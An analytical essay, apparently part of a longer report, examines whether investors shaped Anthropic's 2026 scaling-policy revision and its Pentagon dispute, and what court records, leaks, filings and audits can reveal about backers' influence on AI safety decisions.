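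Critics appealed to the public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

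Anthropic had already answered the complaint about pausing. It argues in the RSP that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious company loses its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. Outsiders have to trust the founders' judgement about whether safety or sales is driving a decision.

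The statement did not visibly hurt the listing. Anthropic said the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, bringing the public offering to 1.127 billion shares. Investors who agreed with the critics could only have declined to buy, because owning the stock would not have let them force a pause.

The trust is the main remaining check on the founders. The four directors it elects could normally outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on its committee, which the trustees must notify before appointing a new trustee. This gives her early notice of who will supervise the company she helps run, but no veto.

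If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over safety, the founders could ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. The outcome might then depend, as it did at OpenAI, on whether employees believed the directors or the chief executive.

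## Whether investors moved Anthropic's commitments in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which no longer commits it to pause unilaterally if its models become too dangerous. Two days later, it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, and its investors had money at stake in both decisions.

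### What version 3.0 changed

In earlier editions of its safety policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until the required safeguards were ready, however long that took and whatever other developers did.

That commitment was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for its most capable future models largely undefined and its board could revise the policy. According to Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, earlier versions also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

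Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. The two lists differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model would not help state-backed attackers or malicious insiders cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, monitor its own AI development more closely and publish its findings, but it does not guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

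Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Outsiders may learn more from these documents than they did from the old policy. But Anthropic could report that a model was dangerous and still proceed if it had the required approvals.

The only firm promises to delay that remain are in an appendix about competitors. The appendix defines a "highly capable" model as one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of a large, top-tier research team.

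| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument | To match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
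| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are each a month away from finishing a highly capable model. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Investors would probably press hardest for speed then. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to finish its safeguards first or publicly rewrite the rule.

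Later versions did not restore the old commitment. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but Anthropic described that version's changes as mostly clarifications. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside reviews.

Version 3.4, published in July, changed the test for a highly capable model, on which both promises to delay depend. The February test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. The second condition is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

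### Anthropic's reasons for the change

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk, but the results did not prove high risk either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

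The second reason was that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act. Third, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited RAND's finding that the highest level of security against theft by states was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, put more weight on competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes him telling TIME that making unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

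Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, gave the most detailed account. He wrote that he had been pressing for this revision since February 2025. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, and he thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good.

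He also described heavy pressure inside the company to conclude that its models were still below the thresholds, because the opposite finding could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He did not think the pressure had led anyone to make an unreasonable judgement. His admission that the pressure existed makes his account more believable, since it does not flatter his employer.

Commercial costs were also part of the reasoning. Karnofsky wrote that he wanted the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He did not say that investors had asked for anything. He mentioned fundraising only once, to say that he expected Anthropic's rivals to raise money more easily if Anthropic paused.

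### The $30 billion funding round

Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors by early March 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Half of it came in a February round that valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic needed this kind of funding to train its next models, so investors had the means to influence its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

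Investors also had a motive. In a court declaration that March, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said investors supply capital "because they believe Anthropic's models will remain at or near the frontier" (quoted in the Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*). A promise to stop training while rivals continued would conflict with that belief, so an investor who read the old RSP closely might have wanted it changed.

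No published document or witness links an investor to the 2026 revision of Anthropic's commitments. Investors do not appear in Anthropic's announcement or the policy's change log. Karnofsky wrote that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws, and Kaplan's quoted remark was about competitors.

The timing slightly supports Anthropic's case. Karnofsky began pressing for the change a year before the February round, so that round cannot have given him the idea. But Anthropic also raised money during that year, and the prospect of a much larger round could have made the board more willing to approve his proposal, though no published evidence shows that it did.

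The case resembles that of the hypothetical developer Larkfield, whose own safety team had proposed shorter tests before its cloud supplier complained, except that there is no known complaint in Anthropic's case. Investors had the means to influence Anthropic's policy, and the policy changed, but there is no known evidence that they asked for the change or caused it.

Another possible motive is avoiding fines under California's SB 53. This is less likely because Anthropic says it addresses such laws through separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework.

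### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was the first of its peers to supply AI for classified work, which it did through Amazon's cloud. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (renamed the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a later court opinion.

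Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

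Anthropic published RSP 3.0 on the day of the meeting with Hegseth, but the timing was probably a coincidence. Karnofsky and his colleagues had been working on the revision for a year. The bans were contract terms about what customers could do with Claude, whereas the RSP covers how Anthropic handles catastrophic risks from its own models.

### What the investors did

The best evidence of investor pressure is Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, published on 4 March and based on seven sources. It reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had discussed the dispute with Amodei. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had been in contact with Anthropic's executives and were talking to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors were also contacting people they knew in the Trump administration.

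The investors mainly wanted to avoid a ban on Claude that would cover every company working for the Pentagon. They told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted it to find a solution. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of building relationships with them. One person briefed on the matter called this "an ego and diplomacy problem".

This documented request was to settle the dispute, not to drop the limits, and a settlement might have preserved them. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, and Sam Altman said it also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If he described it accurately, Anthropic's investors could reasonably have hoped for a similar deal.

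The reported talks also took place "in recent days", mostly or entirely after Anthropic had refused, so they are evidence about whether Anthropic would hold its position but not about how it decided to refuse.

Amazon was careful in public. In *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Yet a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth with concerns about such designations, without naming Anthropic.

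Other backers' silence is hard to interpret. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might anger the administration further. Another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, so an investor that looked indifferent may have been doing what the company wanted.

Mathews (2026) spoke to six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found that they also disagreed about the limits themselves. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap did not agree with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but warned that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not help.

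Mathews notes that the largest investors' views would matter more than those of the roughly 270 others. None of the largest investors is on record asking Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms.

The government's actions also reached Anthropic through its investors. Rao wrote that a major investor had told him the department had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. That investor would have had reason to worry about those companies as well as its Anthropic shares.

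Amodei softened his tone but did not give way on the limits themselves. He apologised for a leaked memo to staff about the dispute, then sued the government on the next working day. The apology fits what frustrated investors wanted, but the leak gave him an obvious reason to apologise even without pressure from them.

### The revenue at stake

The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The supply chain label put much more revenue at risk, because other customers might decide that using Claude was too risky. Anthropic executives told the court that the blacklisting could affect billions in sales and harm the company's reputation (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*).

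- Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from work for the department alone, and several billion across the whole business.
- Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue.
- Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million and one customer that had halved a $10 million contract.

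The executives made these estimates to persuade a court that the harm was serious, so the estimates may be too high. But they show that Anthropic's leaders were prepared to risk far more than one contract.

The dispute also brought in customers. Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic had a record day for new sign-ups. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not be seen to give in without alienating employees and the consumers his stance had attracted. Investors therefore had a financial reason to want him to hold firm as well as one to want him to settle.

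Anthropic's sales kept growing, from an annual rate of about $19 billion in early March to at least $46 billion by the second quarter. Anthropic still says the designation cost it billions in lost business, which is possible if sales would otherwise have grown faster. In March, investors couldn't have known how well the company would do.

### The dispute by late 2026

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

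On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depended on what the company did, not why. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. If she is right, the ruling makes limits like Anthropic's more expensive for every developer that sells to the government, and gives investors more reason to object to those limits.

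On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

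Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by June. None of these accounts describes Anthropic giving up either limit, even as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

### Why the comparison is inconclusive

Anthropic changed the RSP without any documented request from investors, and kept its usage limits despite documented pressure to settle.

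| Step | RSP 3.0 | Pentagon dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Investors were supplying $30 billion | Anthropic would need more of their money |
| Request | None documented | To find a solution; no reported request to drop the limits |
| Change | Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause | Anthropic kept its limits; Amodei apologised for his tone |
| Cause | No evidence that investors played a part | Nothing to explain on the limits; no evidence that investors prompted the apology |

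Investors may still have influenced the RSP. Rao's declaration shows that a senior executive understood what investors were paying for, and the people who approved version 3.0 presumably did too. They could have taken investors' likely reaction into account without hearing from any of them.

The investor explanation is also too broad, since it would fit almost any decision that helped Anthropic grow. Supporting it would require a record of executives discussing how investors would react to the old commitment. Competition with other developers explains the change equally well, and the people who made the change cited competition at the time.

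The Pentagon dispute is also a poor guide to how Anthropic would treat the RSP under pressure. The usage limits ruled out two uses of Claude but left Anthropic able to train new models and sell them to almost everyone else. A long pause in training would probably not bring in new customers, and it would threaten Anthropic's place at the frontier, which Rao described as the reason investors fund the company.

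Amodei's refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a large and uncertain loss to keep some commitments. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop training a dangerous model while a rival carried on, which the RSP no longer commits them to do.

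## What court records, leaks and company filings can show

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what its directors said about investors before they approved version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders know much more about OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, mainly because Elon Musk sued both companies. OpenAI may have faced more pressure from its backers than Anthropic did, or it may just have had to hand over more of its records.

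### How Musk's lawsuit produced evidence

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Most of what the lawyers collect never becomes public. In a US case like *Musk v. Altman*, a company email typically reaches readers in five steps.

1. The other side's lawyers ask for documents relevant to their claims.
2. The company searches its files, keeps back confidential legal advice and hands over the rest, often on condition that it stays private.
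3. The other side's lawyers choose the documents that help their case and file them as exhibits.
4. The company asks the judge for permission to black out sensitive details.
5. Journalists read the exhibits and decide what to report.

Many of the documents that GeekWire reviewed became public this way in January 2026. Musk's side had chosen the exhibits, and even a genuine email can mislead if the exhibits leave out a reply that changes its meaning.

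Musk's claims also limited what his lawyers had reason to look for. In January Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him pursue OpenAI for fraud and breach of charitable trust, and Microsoft for helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). His lawyers therefore needed documents about money, control and the founders' promises, and had less use for messages about how long a safety test took.

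The exhibits contain more about Microsoft than about any other backer because Microsoft was a defendant. Thrive and SoftBank were not, so their emails with OpenAI rarely appear in the coverage. Someone who read only these documents might conclude that Microsoft was the only influential backer.

Redactions can also mislead readers, as they did with the text thread about new OpenAI directors until GeekWire reported the hidden names. In 2017 a Microsoft cloud executive told Nadella that the cost of a computing deal with OpenAI made it "a non-starter", but the public version of his email still leaves out the figures.

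The trial corrected some of this imbalance, because OpenAI and Microsoft could question Musk's witnesses and present their own evidence. Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023, testified that her view of the company changed after Microsoft's $10 billion investment and Nadella's part in bringing Altman back. It seemed to her that the protections for the nonprofit's mission "had been ripped out or lost its teeth". But OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that she had voted for that investment (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). She had also left the board before the crisis, and she was hardly a neutral witness, since she has four children with Musk. Her testimony is still sworn evidence of how one former director saw Microsoft's role.

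### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years. Musk said he had realised that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough well before then.

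The verdict was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict, immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, and said she would issue a brief written ruling later, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

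The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk had lost the right to complain by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. Neither side can therefore cite the verdict as a finding about Microsoft's influence, and the verdict makes the emails and testimony neither stronger nor weaker as evidence.

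The court was even further from ruling on safety. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers. The court heard some testimony about OpenAI's review process, including Rosie Campbell's account of the India test. But Law360 reported that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety, and did not let them respond when jurors asked about it. So if Microsoft ever pressed OpenAI to shorten a test, it could easily have gone unmentioned at trial.

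A lawsuit may reveal much less if it settles. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, settled a claim against Apple over the use of ChatGPT in the iPhone. OpenAI, which SpaceXAI was still suing, had to file an emergency motion to see the terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Musk had settled with OpenAI before the trial, Toner and Nadella would not have testified in court.

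### Press sources, leaked memos, filings and inquiries

For developers that have not gone through such a trial, outsiders depend on other kinds of evidence.

| Source | Who chooses what the public sees | Strongest on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court exhibits and testimony | The parties and the judge | Private messages and sworn explanations | Limited to the claims and people in the case |
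| Unnamed press sources | The source and the news outlet | Recent conduct inside a company | Readers can't judge the source's motives |
| Leaked memos | The person who leaks them | An executive's own words | Written for a particular audience |
| Securities filings | The company and its lawyers | Shares, votes and contract terms | Little about private requests |
| Regulators' inquiries | The regulator, after companies ask for redactions | Documents from several companies | Usually about competition, and often late |

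Reporters normally know who their unnamed sources are and can check their accounts with others, but readers often learn only how many sources there were. Eight people told the Financial Times about OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025, which is much stronger evidence than a single account. Testers know how many days they had but may not know what an investor said to the chief executive, so sources like these are good evidence that conduct changed but poor evidence of why.

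A leaked memo can reveal more about the reasons for a decision than a press release would. In his message about Gulf investors, Dario Amodei said he worried that they would gain soft power over Anthropic. But he was writing to staff who might object to taking the money, so he had a reason to sound reluctant.

Securities filings are the most reliable source on who holds which shares and votes, because investors can sue over false statements. But the company controls much of the wording. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June, almost five months before the public could read a version. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reviews such documents, but the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

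Nolan reported that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. One is that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document has little on the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz noticed that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which makes it easy to leave out who would be responsible.

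Anthropic did not have to describe an investor's phone call about a test schedule in any of those pages unless it thought the call mattered to the value of its shares.

Regulators can demand internal documents from companies that nobody has sued, and they don't need those documents to support a client's case. This makes the CMA's decisions and the FTC staff study valuable, though they weren't about safety.

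### How much it means to find nothing

A search that finds no record of pressure can prove very little. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 50% chance that a backer pressed a developer to weaken a safety rule. If it did, there is a 30% chance that someone wrote down something revealing the pressure, and a 20% chance that such a record becomes public. If it didn't, there is no record to find. Even if the search would find any public record, finding none lowers the probability of pressure only from 50% to about 48%.

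Suppose there are 200 developers like this, and 100 of them came under pressure. Thirty of those 100 have a written record of it, and six of those records become public. That leaves 194 developers with no public evidence of pressure, 94 of which were pressured. Finding no evidence about a developer therefore lowers the probability that it was pressured only slightly, from 50% to about 48.5% (94 in 194).

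If lawsuits expose 90% of the records instead, 27 become public, and 73 of the remaining 173 developers, or about 42%, were pressured. If half of all developers were pressured and *d* is the chance that pressure leaves a record that becomes public, the probability that a developer with no public record was pressured is (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

| Assumption | *d* | Probability of pressure if outsiders find nothing |
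| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% leave a record, 20% of records become public | 6% | 48.5% |
| 30% leave a record, 90% become public | 27% | 42.2% |
| 30% leave a record, all become public | 30% | 41.2% |
| 80% leave a record, 20% become public | 16% | 45.7% |
| 80% leave a record, 90% become public | 72% | 21.9% |

Publishing every record would lower the probability only to about 41%, because most of the pressure in the example was never written down. Finding no evidence of pressure is reassuring only when people both keep records and have to disclose them.

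The example also explains why OpenAI looks more influenced than developers that have never faced a lawsuit like Musk's. Among developers that came under pressure, the public would find evidence of it at 27% of those sued and 6% of those not sued. If Microsoft pressed OpenAI as hard as Amazon pressed Anthropic, outsiders would be four and a half times as likely to learn about Microsoft's pressure as about Amazon's.

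The percentages are made up, and 90% is probably too high for Musk's case, since his lawyers were not looking mainly for pressure on safety tests. At 50%, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 46%. OpenAI was also sued over its change from a charity into a business dependent on Microsoft, so the developer with the most visible records may also have had an unusually influential backer.

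The messages about directors and the testimony about Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff mean the same whether or not other developers have been to court. But comparisons between developers are less reliable, because a lack of similar disclosures about Anthropic or Google DeepMind is only weak evidence that their backers stayed out of safety decisions.

### Influence that leaves no record

On the morning after Altman's dismissal, Nadella texted him, "Call when done." Outsiders can guess what Nadella wanted to discuss only because a message that evening set out Microsoft's plan. When no written message follows a call, outsiders have only what the two people remember and are willing to tell.

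If executives expect an investor to dislike a delay and so never propose one, even a complete set of emails would contain no proposal and no request from the investor. Testimony can sometimes reveal this kind of influence, because a lawyer can ask a director what she was thinking. Toner's account of how Microsoft's offer affected the board is an example. Such evidence depends on the witness being honest and knowing her own reasons.

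Influence is harder still to identify when an investor and a developer already share beliefs. In June 2019 Kevin Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models. OpenAI's founders had also wanted a counterweight to Google. Two companies that fear the same rival can agree to hurry without either persuading the other, and an outsider reading their friendly emails later might mistake agreement for obedience. Showing that Microsoft influenced OpenAI's pace would require evidence that OpenAI would have moved more slowly with a different investor.

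Scott's email became public by chance, first appearing in the antitrust case against Google, which was not about OpenAI's safety policy.

### What better disclosure could add

Developers could publish the contract terms that affect safety and still keep prices secret. The useful terms would be whom the developer must consult before a release, what later payments depend on, and whether a backer may use a model that the developer has withheld. If Amazon and OpenAI published the milestone for Amazon's $35 billion payment, for example, outsiders would know whether delaying a model could delay the payment. Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, covering the risks to the public, and these terms could go there. They would be evidence only that a backer or supplier had the means to influence safety decisions.

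To learn who requested a change to a safety framework and what caused it, outsiders would need a dated log of the reasons for each change. The log should record who first proposed the change, when, and whether any investor, parent or supplier had commented on it. In the hypothetical case of Larkfield, a log showing that its safety team proposed shorter tests in January would have shown that Corvane's complaint in March did not prompt the proposal. Karnofsky's account of the RSP revision provides some of this information, but he was explaining a decision that his employer had an interest in defending. A company could also write convenient reasons in a log, though this is harder to do before anyone knows which reasons will need defending.

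Employees could fill some of the gaps if they could speak safely, but an exit agreement that OpenAI (2024) used gave departing staff 60 days to sign or lose the shares they had already earned. They had to promise not to disparage OpenAI or interfere with its relationships with investors and suppliers, and to keep the agreement secret. OpenAI could demand the shares back from anyone who broke these promises. Former staff could still give information to government agencies, but someone who told a reporter about a cloud company's demands might have lost most of their savings. In May 2024, after the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce the ban on disparagement.

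Later protections are better, but they mostly cover reports of broken rules. Anthropic gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If an investor persuaded a board to loosen a safety framework through the proper procedure, staff might have no violation to report.

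Outside auditors could also look at lawful changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including governance records and staff interviews. The audits would cover how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. An auditor with that access could read the board's minutes and ask the head of testing whether anyone outside the company had wanted a shorter schedule. Unlike a plaintiff's lawyer, the auditor would have no reason to look only for damaging answers.

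The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The proposal calls for the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would mean relying less on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and according to the proposal, neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, an executive could probably hide an investor's call from an auditor.

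Auditors can face financial pressure too, because a developer that pays for its audit can favour a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for disclosure of financial ties, and for waiting periods before people move between AI companies and their auditors. They also suggest that investors help fund studies of audit quality. Those studies would need similar safeguards if the audits examined what investors had asked for. Some of the researchers work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but their argument that companies shouldn't check their own work is still a good one.

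Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits reveal about backers will depend on what auditors may examine and how much of their findings the public can read. An audit that only checks whether a developer followed its published framework could catch a skipped test, but it would not show that a backer had already got the test removed from the framework unless the auditors could also read the developer's correspondence with its investors and suppliers.
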